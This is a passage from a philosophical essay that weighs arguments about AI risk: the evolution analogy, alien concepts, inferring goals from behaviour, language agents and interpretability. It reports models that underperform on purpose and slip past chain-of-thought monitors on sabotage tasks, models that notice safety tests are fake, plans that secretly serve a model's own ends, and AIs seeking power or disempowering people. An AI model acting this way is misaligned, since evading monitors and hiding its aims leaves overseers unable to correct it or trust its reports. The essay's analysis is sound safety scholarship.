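*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined whether such goals are predictable from a system's training. Brown and Young trained programs to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. A program earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each move that didn't reach it. They then trained some programs again, with a different object, much as developers train language models in several stages. They tested each program 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, and recorded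 which object it reached first.

Brown and Young first analysed 108 programs that had never seen two objects at once, so their training gave them no reason to make consistent choices. Even so, giving every object a score summarised each program's choices fairly well. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that the program chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead about 88%. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the program chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

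The scores depended on the whole course of training. Programs still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the program valued that feature more and was slower to value the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what the program ended up pursuing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line, so neither result would have predicted the other.

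Brown and Young also extended the data to 298 programs and built a simple model that simulates how training changes a few quantities, then uses them to predict the program's choices. They report that it predicts well, even for kinds of training history that weren't used to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book that it may be impossible, even in principle, to predict from an AI's training what it will end up caring about. Brown and Young's result is evidence against that, though only for coloured shapes in a maze.

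### Whether training resembles evolution

Critics of the analogy point out that natural selection has much cruder control over brains than training has over networks. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, note that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, adjusts every number inside it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that what most animals learn disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in the mix of genes.

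Barnett and colleagues, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, therefore think that training is more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They say that in that case you do get what you train for.

But evolution has already disposed children to care about approval, imitate the people around them and feel shame. The same upbringing wouldn't make a crocodile disapprove of moneylending. So the example shows that training can instil values in a learner that is ready to acquire them, and we need separate evidence about whether a neural network is such a learner.

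Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent has finer control, but they think this makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they explain why natural selection sometimes produces people who really care about honesty. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A complete guide to when lying is safe would take many genes, while a disposition to be honest takes fewer and makes people look honest in most situations. Real friendship is similarly a simple way to look like a good friend.

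A large neural network can store far more information than the human genome. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the genome. A model this large could store a huge number of separate patterns for seeming honest without having honesty as a motive.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because a network with room for a long list of tricks won't necessarily learn one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some preference for simple solutions, and the network that learned addition from 992 problems had ample room to memorise them instead. The reply also weakens the original analogy. If the difference between genes and networks is large enough to remove the causes of human honesty, it may also be large enough to change how proxies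 form. Yudkowsky and Soares advise care with biological comparisons because the two processes are so different.

*IABIED Book Review* defends the analogy in another way. When the reward comes from a model that imitates human raters, developers must first train that model. This is a little like genes building a brain's reward system, which then shapes what the animal learns. The similarity is real, but developers can inspect the resulting behaviour, collect new ratings and build a better reward model.

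Because developers can intervene, another online essay, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares them to breeders instead of natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers are more like natural selection than like engineers, because they reward good behaviour without knowing what produces it inside the system. But dog breeders didn't know which genes made dogs tame either, and they still got tame dogs by watching how each generation behaved and choosing accordingly. So it is possible to get roughly what you select for without understanding the mechanism.

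Breeders could see how a tame dog behaves around people, which was what they cared about, but developers can't watch how a system behaves once it is powerful enough to disregard them. The breeding analogy therefore gives us reason to expect good results in situations that developers can test, and much less reason to expect them in other situations.

### Knowing what honesty is

Carlsmith raises a different objection to the analogy. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. But a language model already has a concept of honesty from pretraining when developers start rewarding honest behaviour, and Carlsmith thinks this makes the model's motives more likely to be organised around that concept.

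In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is true but "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of Shakespeare's complete works, and correcting their typing errors. The chance of success rises enormously but is still negligible.

The comparison assumes the conclusion it should support. We know the monkeys have no chance because we know they type at random. Carlsmith is asking whether training is about as bad at producing honesty as a monkey is at producing Shakespeare, and counting the ways to fail can't answer that for a process that isn't random.

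Their better reply is that knowing about a motive differs from having it, a point Dung makes about moral understanding. A model that predicts human conversation has to know what drunk people say, but it doesn't have to get drunk. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that early understanding raises the chance of the right motive, which the reply doesn't refute.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* discusses some experimental evidence on whether training makes use of a model's moral concepts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code, and the models also began to declare themselves Nazis and behave badly in other ways. If bad behaviours go together like this, good ones may too, and training a model to be good in one respect might make it better in general.

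Yudkowsky and Soares consider this slightly good news, but they doubt that the model's idea of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. It might, for example, give too much weight to social approval. They mention that Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also say that light adjustments can make a model profess either virtue or vice, so the concept doesn't firmly control the system.

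The result seems more damaging to the squirrel picture than they allow. The training could have produced a narrow habit of writing bad code, but it seems instead to have drawn on something like a general concept of being bad, which is a human concept. But the result also supports their view that training has surprising effects, because nothing in an exercise about faulty code mentions Nazis.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares would "mostly guess" that AIs will not come to care about people even slightly just because human wellbeing comes up so often in their training text. This guess is fairly tentative, given how confident the book it supports is. They note that people do pick up odd concerns this way, but they think that even an AI that cared about us would have to care in the right way.

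### Parables in place of evidence

Barnett and colleagues criticise the book for offering stories instead of data. By their count, the chapter on training has about 800 words of dialogue between the aliens and over 1,400 about Mink's imaginary makers, and contains almost no research on real AI systems. They say a theory whose predictions are only about future superintelligence can't be tested until it is too late. The supplement does list some bad behaviour by real chatbots, but Barnett and colleagues consider that behaviour humanlike.

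They also think the argument about hidden motives would make us suspicious of everyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everybody. Either motive would explain the cookies, but nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie example is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people in general, and very few of them poison their colleagues. Step 2 casts doubt on whether we have similar knowledge about AI. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a bad motive isn't evidence for it. An AI's record of good behaviour should somewhat raise our confidence in its motives, unless a badly motivated AI would have been just as likely to behave well.

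In the comments under their essay, one reader replied that some arguments about AI have to rely on logic. A weak system may be unable to deceive its trainers, so the absence of deception in weak systems tells us little about strong ones. The reader added that when researchers deliberately produce a worrying behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy. This is a fair reply about deception by future systems. But people train AI systems every day, so researchers can test on present systems whether training selects for proxies. *IABIED Book Review* remarks that the book doesn't seem to mention the coin experiment, which would have supported the claim about proxies better than Mink does.

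### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the argument counts against much more than AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he summarises it as two claims. The first is that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. We therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most things they might want would lead them to kill us. The second claim is that joy and other valuable states of mind are rare, so AIs probably won't have them.

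Hanson replies that the same argument applies to our own descendants. Culture and natural selection will change them too, and we can't foresee what they will want. If they become far more powerful than people who haven't changed, the argument implies that they will kill those people and live without joy. Few of us believe this about our great-great-grandchildren, so Hanson concludes that the reasoning is flawed.

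He considers two possible differences between AIs and humans. AI might change faster, but he thinks culture also changes quickly and doesn't see why clock time should matter. Human desires might be harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare, that a mind's training tells us nothing about what it will later want, and that all our influence over AI has to come early. People might keep reacting to what AIs do, and rewarding them for it, for a long time.

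A reply in the comments compares the problem to designing an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck it, but competent engineers can improve the design. On this view, our descendants can keep what is valuable because people who value it will take care to pass it on.

The reply shows that someone can worry about AI without condemning all change. But AI developers aren't making random changes either. They are trying to build a helpful system but don't understand well how it works, so they fall somewhere between the engineer and the person banging iron. Hanson also gives too little attention to a difference between our descendants and AIs. Our descendants will start with human brains and human parents, which is good evidence about them even if we can't guess their tastes. AIs start with human text, which is weaker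 evidence but much better than none.

Hanson's objection is strongest against the inference that because we can't foresee what AIs will want, what they want will be terrible. A medieval farmer couldn't have foreseen video games or veganism, but he would have been wrong to conclude that people today would care about nothing he cared about.

### Unforeseeable or worthless

The evolution analogy supports the claim that the details of a trained mind's aims are hard to foresee. Knowing that natural selection favours leaving descendants wouldn't have let anyone predict sucralose. The maze experiments show the same difficulty on a small scale, since colour dominated in one and shape in another. The broad outline was easier to predict. The second alien in the book's own story correctly expected people to want things that used to go along with leaving descendants. An observer of AI might similarly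 expect drives that went along with high reward, without knowing exactly which.

Claiming that the aims will be worthless to us goes much further. *IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery analogy to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident about an outcome they can't describe. Nobody knows which number will win, but anyone holding a ticket can be confident of losing. This reasoning requires the range of aims valuable to us to be extremely small, as implied by value fragility, the claim that a world strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing to humans. It also requires training to be hardly more likely to produce aims in that range than a lottery ticket is to win.

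Evolution doesn't show that training is so inaccurate. Humans are a mixed result if we judge them by how many copies of their genes exist. Many people use contraception, but there are more than eight billion of us, and most people's wants still lead them to eat and to look after their children. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that our drives will move further from fitness as technology gives us more options, and that a superintelligence would have far more options still. They may be right, but we can't infer from one species' history so far how far its wants will eventually drift, let alone how far an AI's will.

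## Whether the aims of an unfamiliar mind can be read

Step 5 of the argument is that if training gives a system aims its makers didn't intend, nobody can yet discover those aims by studying the finished system. Working out what a human wants is already hard, and it would be harder with an AI that thought in concepts people don't have.

### Concepts that no human has

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Someone gives an AI the community's medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and traffic data, and the AI picks out one crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of this factor. The factor might be a parasite that thrives in certain weather.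 But it might also be what Cappelen and Dever call alien content, something that no human language can describe because people have never sorted the world in a way that puts those three things together.

In this case we at least know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have the factor. With enough examples we might learn the category, much as children learn what counts as a dog. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that makes maps and keeps redesigning how it makes them. It might come to combine distance, time and politics in a single layout, using symbols that mean nothing on their own, until people could no longer recognise the result as a map.

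Fluent English doesn't rule out alien content. If a program prints "Lucie is high risk", the words alone don't show that it means what a bank manager would mean by them. It might be using our words to express a category of its own.

Alien content matters for safety because people state rules in human concepts. Cappelen and Dever's example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Nobody could give that rule to an AI that had no concept of injury or harm. We would have to work out which of its concepts came close enough to ours and state a rule in those instead.

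To find that concept, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what gives the AI's concepts their meaning, a subject philosophers call metasemantics. On one well-known theory, for example, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers links our use of the name back to him. For an AI, the corresponding facts might concern its training or how other systems respond to its output. We would check whether facts about human flourishing determine what a given concept applies to. We would also ask what purpose it serves for us to distinguish flourishing lives from failing ones, and whether the AI's concept could serve a similar purpose.

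Reading the aims of an unfamiliar mind has been compared to recognising a recession among creatures who have no banks or jobs. Because a recession is a kind of economic slowdown, a drop in how much the creatures barter could count as one, but all of them needing a haircut could not.

This approach is better at finding concepts that might match ours than at confirming that one does. Suppose an AI has a concept that covers damage to human bodies. Facts about human flourishing help explain why it has the concept, and in most situations the concept agrees with our concept of harm. But it includes surgery and leaves out keeping someone comfortably sedated for life. If we translated this concept as "harm", the AI could perfectly follow a rule against harm and still sedate people for life.

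Cappelen and Dever describe much of their paper as exploratory and don't claim that existing systems have alien content. They call AI systems "fundamentally different, but not alien", because people build them to draw distinctions that people care about, such as the one between malignant and benign tumours.

### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme* (1973) that we can't make sense of profound contrasts between ways of conceptualising the world. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he associated each way of conceptualising the world with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A wholly alien set of concepts would then go with a language that nobody could translate into ours, and it is hard to see what reason we could have for calling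 it a language.

His reasoning depends on how we interpret anyone at all. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it starts to rain. We guess that the word means "rain", but only because we assume that she notices the rain and says what she thinks. If she might be wrong about nearly everything, the word could mean anything. We therefore have to start by assuming that she is mostly right and mostly rational. This is called the principle of charity. We can later find her mistaken about particular things, but only if we agree with her about much else. Someone who thinks whales are fish must know a fair amount about whales, or we would have no reason to say that the mistake was about whales.

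On Davidson's view, we have no grounds for saying that a creature has beliefs and desires unless we can interpret it as largely rational, with mostly true beliefs. He would therefore deny that there could be a mind that nobody could ever interpret, and would consider the idea incoherent even if we think we can imagine such a mind.

Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that an alien is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its own. They add that Davidson's method works only on things that have beliefs and desires, or something like them, and AI systems may not. A follower of Davidson could accept much of this. Anyone who can tell that an alien is sorting objects has already interpreted much of what it does, and on Davidson's view a system without beliefs isn't a mind.

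A system that could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth would be just as dangerous whether or not philosophers had good reasons to call it a mechanism rather than a mind.

The risk argument doesn't depend on the AI's mind being impossible to interpret. Bostrom's sand-counting AI believes that Boracay is an island, that eight comes after seven, and that people can switch off computers. Nearly all its beliefs are true and it reasons well, so it easily passes Davidson's test. It would still pass if we extended the test to desires, because most of its desires are instrumental. It wants a boat, a good microscope, accurate records and no interruptions, which are all things we can understand wanting, and its only strange desire is the final goal they serve.

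Davidson's argument therefore rules out only the extreme claim that an AI might be a mind nobody could ever understand. A mind can share most of our beliefs but few of our final goals. Optimists can still conclude from his argument that any real mind can be interpreted in principle. But interpretation needs evidence, and with a powerful AI the decisive evidence might come too late to be useful.

### Why behaviour does not fix goals

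*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete evidence about an agent's behaviour would not determine its goals. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the same mathematics applies when people try to work out a machine's goals from its behaviour.

One model divides an agent into two parts. Its reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. Its planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, bias and incompetence. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and must infer both p and R from it.

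Suppose an AI looks after a greenhouse. It can either water the plants or leave them dry, and it always waters them. The table gives two reward functions it might have.

| Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 1 | −1 |
| Leave them dry | 0 | 0 |

Watching an AI water plants, however long we watch, won't tell us what it wants. Suppose the reward function R assigns 1 to watering the plants and 0 to leaving them dry. If the AI has R and picks the action with the highest reward, it waters the plants. If it has −R and picks the action with the lowest reward, it also waters them, because −1 is less than 0. In the first case the AI wants the plants to live and acts sensibly. In the second it would prefer them dry, but always does the opposite of what it wants. It might also have no preferences and water the plants whatever the rewards are.

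The same trick works for any agent, however complicated. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner, because we can always choose one that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour we observed.

Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists often do, gives little reason to choose the planner p and reward function R over the planner −p and reward function −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for −p and −R can consist of the program for p and R plus a brief instruction to reverse both signs. That instruction is no longer for a human being than for a thermostat, so the two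 hypotheses are about equally simple.

When program length is converted into probability in the usual way, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a brief instruction that adds ten bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. But which hypothesis needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for finding the lowest cost, for example, might describe the minimiser more briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some artificial languages, and that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

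A preference for simplicity can also favour explanations that nobody would believe. One very simple hypothesis is that an agent wants to do what it does in every situation, and therefore never makes a mistake. A believable account of a person has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such accounts are too long for a simplicity rule to favour, though they don't claim to have proved this.

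If two hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour, someone who only wants to know what the AI will do next doesn't have to choose between them, but the choice matters once the AI changes. Suppose engineers improve the greenhouse AI's planner so that it now picks the action its reward function scores highest. The AI will keep watering if that function is R, but if it is −R, the AI will stop and the plants will die.

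The same problem arises in more realistic cases than a system that always does the opposite of what it wants. If an AI deletes a folder that its user needed, it may have been trying to help and made a mistake, or it may not have cared about the user's files. Better planning would prevent the mistake, but it would make an indifferent AI more effective at whatever it was doing instead.

People often agree when they judge one another's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They don't think we could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It rules out the greenhouse AI that always acts against its own wishes, because an agent that reliably keeps plants alive acts just as one that wanted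 them alive would.

Charity is less helpful with the deleted folder, because both explanations describe a fairly rational agent. If a colleague had deleted it, we would rely on our sense of what people are like, but that is of little use for inferring an AI's aims. Even humans don't all make the same assumptions about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour.

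The theorem is only about behaviour, but the makers of an AI can also look inside it. If they found a number in the greenhouse AI that went up when the plants were watered, they could raise or lower it themselves and see what the AI did next.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

We need some reason to think a language model has aims before we look for them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong, but consider the question about action open.

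One example is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody described the rules or the board to it, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then used probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This counts somewhat against alien content, because the model learned from move lists alone to track the same board that human players see.

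Reading a model's aims this way would be much harder. The researchers could train their probes because they knew the true position in every game, but nobody has a list of correct answers about a model's aims.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, a view they attribute to Davidson and Daniel Dennett. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps, seem to fit. Such an agent divides a task into parts, writes a plan, follows it, and revises it when a test fails, so it is natural to say that the agent believes there is a bug and wants to fix it.

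The user supplies an AI agent's goal, and agents typically start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious problem for the view that models have beliefs and desires. We expect someone who wants something to try various ways of getting it, and to still want it when we rephrase the question.

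One response they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it, whether or not it believes what it says.

These responses have different consequences for safety. If each conversation creates its own agent, developers would have to check each agent's aims separately. If one goal lies behind all the conversations, developers have a definite goal to look for, but the model's own statements are a bad guide to it. If models have no desires at all, we would have to restate the argument in terms of how they tend to behave, and those tendencies could be just as hard to predict.

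In their later book *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, though in the 2024 paper they thought that AI systems plausibly have no desires. They warn against concluding from a model's bizarre mistakes that it has no mind. Aliens with perfect memories might conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. The warning is sensible, but establishing that something has a mind is only the first step in finding out what it wants.

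### Agents that plan in English

If a machine wrote down its goals and plans in ordinary sentences and acted on them, we could learn what it wanted by reading them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that some machines already work this way. A language agent, in their sense, combines a language model with files of English sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. A program passes the relevant sentences to the model, prompts it for a plan, and stores the plan in the files. In a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore began one day with the goal of running in a local election, and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him. Anyone could learn what Sam was trying to do by reading his files.

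Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the neural network inside a language agent is as hard to understand as a brain. But they think we can explain what the agent does by its reasons, just as we explain what people do without examining their neurons. They also think that language agents are easier to give the right goals to, and that dangerous ones are easier to detect and disable.

They show how this might affect the overall risk by adjusting one of Carlsmith's estimates. Assuming that someone builds a general AI, he multiplied the probabilities of four claims: that it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power, that some of them will meet situations in which they seek power, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

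| Estimate | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original | 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 | about 10% |
| With cautious reductions for language agents | 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 | about 1.9% |
| With large reductions for language agents | 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 | about 0.05% |

The two lower figures differ nearly fortyfold only because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried two ways of turning phrases such as "very substantially" into numbers. The calculation makes their reasoning clear, but it isn't independent evidence that the risk is so low.

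We can learn what an agent wants from a sentence in a file only if the agent uses that sentence in the expected way. Someone could build an agent that did the opposite of every goal on its list, which would bring back the greenhouse problem. A reader who knew how the program used the list could easily correct for that. A language model that had developed its own goals and wrote plans that secretly served them would be harder to correct for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model whose plan for a Valentine's Day party is really meant to advance its own ends.

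They think this is unlikely, because the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent. The model also doesn't learn while the agent is running, so it could carry out a long scheme only by storing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. This was a better answer in 2023 than it is now. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents, so we can't assume a model doesn't know that its answers control one.

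Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and others published a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of its model GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI described the change as "a substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

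OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model has become better at avoiding them.

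None of this shows that Astra thinks in alien concepts. Its written reasoning is still in readable language, and a person might also keep incriminating thoughts out of a diary. So a mind can be hard to read without being strange. The same overview shows that a model can become harder to read while its measured behaviour improves, so being harder to read doesn't by itself mean that a model's aims have got worse.

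Reasoning that never appears in words would be harder to deal with. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected demand for understandable products to push companies towards language agents. That pressure may exist, but companies also have reasons to adopt the design that performs best, even if nobody can read its reasoning.

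### Reading what a model does not write

Researchers can also look for thoughts that a model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As a language model processes text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. The researchers calculated how a slight change to these numbers would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand pieces of text. They could then get a short list of the words the model was disposed to produce at any point in its processing, even if it never produced them.

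In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but the words they found inside the model included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The method also picked up signs of bad intentions. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, the researchers found "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests they found "fake" and "fictional", as though the model had recognised that the situation wasn't real. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed previously hidden malicious tendencies. This is further reason to doubt Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that a model won't know much about its own situation.

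When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the whole set of sayable representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for detecting dangerous plans, because long-term deception would presumably take complex reasoning, some of which might have to pass through the part of the model that researchers can read. However, most of the model's representations lie outside that part, and Gurnee and colleagues believe their method captures it only approximately.

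A list of words also doesn't, by itself, show what a model aims to do. "Trick" might appear because the model intends to trick someone, or because it suspects that someone is trying to trick it. The researchers knew which reading was correct for the malicious coder because they already knew how it had been disposed to behave. They would not know this about a model whose aims were unknown.

The basic method is also limited to concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one. If a model had a concept like the one Cappelen and Dever imagine, which links certain patients, a flock of birds and a patch of weather, the method might produce nothing recognisable, or a few apparently unrelated words that a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. The method therefore works best on concepts people already have. These may include much of what matters in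 a model that learned from human writing, but the method would help least with a mind whose concepts were alien.

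## From unknown aims to catastrophe

Suppose steps 1 to 6 are right, and nobody knows what a powerful AI ultimately wants. According to step 7, we can still predict that the AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe. Whether these claims are consistent depends on what we can't predict: the AI's aims, its particular actions or the outcome.

### Aims, actions and outcomes

A beginner who plays chess against a strong program knows it is trying to win. She can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still expect to lose, and the stronger the program is, the surer she can be. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that Deep Blue's makers similarly knew it would try to win but didn't know what it would do on each turn.

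Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. If someone could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy's proof rules out only complete prediction, and he accepts that we can still do better than guesswork. For example, a child can predict that a superintelligence trying to win at noughts and crosses will complete a row when it can. Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow, because a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can be sure of the result without being able to predict the opponent's moves.

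The way an AI reaches a result can matter as much as the result. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Someone who had predicted only that the AI would find a cure might have been right, but would not have foreseen the catastrophe.

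The chess player can predict the result only because she knows the program's aim. If she didn't know whether it was trying to win or to lose, she could infer from its strength only that it would probably get whichever result it was aiming for. Anyone facing a powerful AI with unknown aims is in this position. Any agent smarter than we are, even a kind one, will normally act in ways we can't predict, but if we can't predict its aims either, we lose our usual way of predicting the outcome.

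### What Rice's theorem shows

Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2006 draft that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies. This is an instance of Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

To see why, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program multiplies. For any other program X, we could write a new program that first runs X, ignores its result, and then multiplies two numbers. The new program multiplies only if X eventually finishes. So we could find out whether X ever finishes by checking the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can find this out for every program, so the checker can't exist.

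If we replace "multiplies" with "never gives a harmful answer", the same reasoning shows that no general test can sort all possible AI programs into safe and dangerous ones. But as Yudkowsky noted, engineers can choose designs they understand. A programmer can read a short multiplication program and prove that it works. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff similarly say, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that even if we can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, we may be able to predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design.

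Rice's theorem therefore gives no special reason to fear AI. It applies just as much to the set of all possible calculators, and we trust the ones we use. But the makers of a large neural network don't understand the finished design well enough to prove much about it, and that would be a problem even if the theorem were false.

### Three ways to predict a superintelligence

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict how a superintelligence will behave, which are to rely on the competence of its designers, to start from the human brain it was copied from, and to ask what would be useful for almost any goal. If the designers succeed, a more intelligent AI will just be better at pursuing the goal they chose. A copied brain would be harder to predict, because the copying or later enhancements could corrupt the person's motives.

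Predictions based on what would be useful for almost any goal become more reliable as an AI becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

An Arbital entry quoted by Yampolskiy illustrates this kind of inference. Suppose we found a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could recognise that it was well designed for moving energy around without knowing what the aliens wanted the energy for.

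Bostrom adds that we can use such reasoning to predict what an AI will try to get, but not how it will try to get it. A superintelligence might get resources through a plan that no human would think of, perhaps one that uses undiscovered physics. The AI would then resemble the chess program, except that we would know some of its intermediate objectives but not the final goal they served.

### Why expect harm and not benefit?

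If we know nothing about an AI's final goal, that goal might be to cover the Earth in paperclips or to end disease. Ignorance alone gives us no reason to expect the bad goal. Defenders of step 7 need two further premises, instrumental convergence and value fragility, each of which rules out a way for things to turn out well.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to show that an AI with strange aims wouldn't leave us alone, because it would want resources and security whatever its final goal was. Value fragility is supposed to make it very unlikely that an AI that took control of the world would happen to create a future people would like, because even a small error in its values could ruin the result.

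The two premises aren't equally necessary. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes several ways power-seeking could lead to catastrophe. Losing power to an AI might be a catastrophe in itself. The AI might use its power to achieve a disastrous final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people because this was the best way to secure its position.

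Only the danger from the AI's final goal depends on value fragility. An AI that killed everyone to secure its power would cause a catastrophe even if it then used the planet for something good. The argument therefore depends more on instrumental convergence than on value fragility.

### How instrumental convergence is supposed to work

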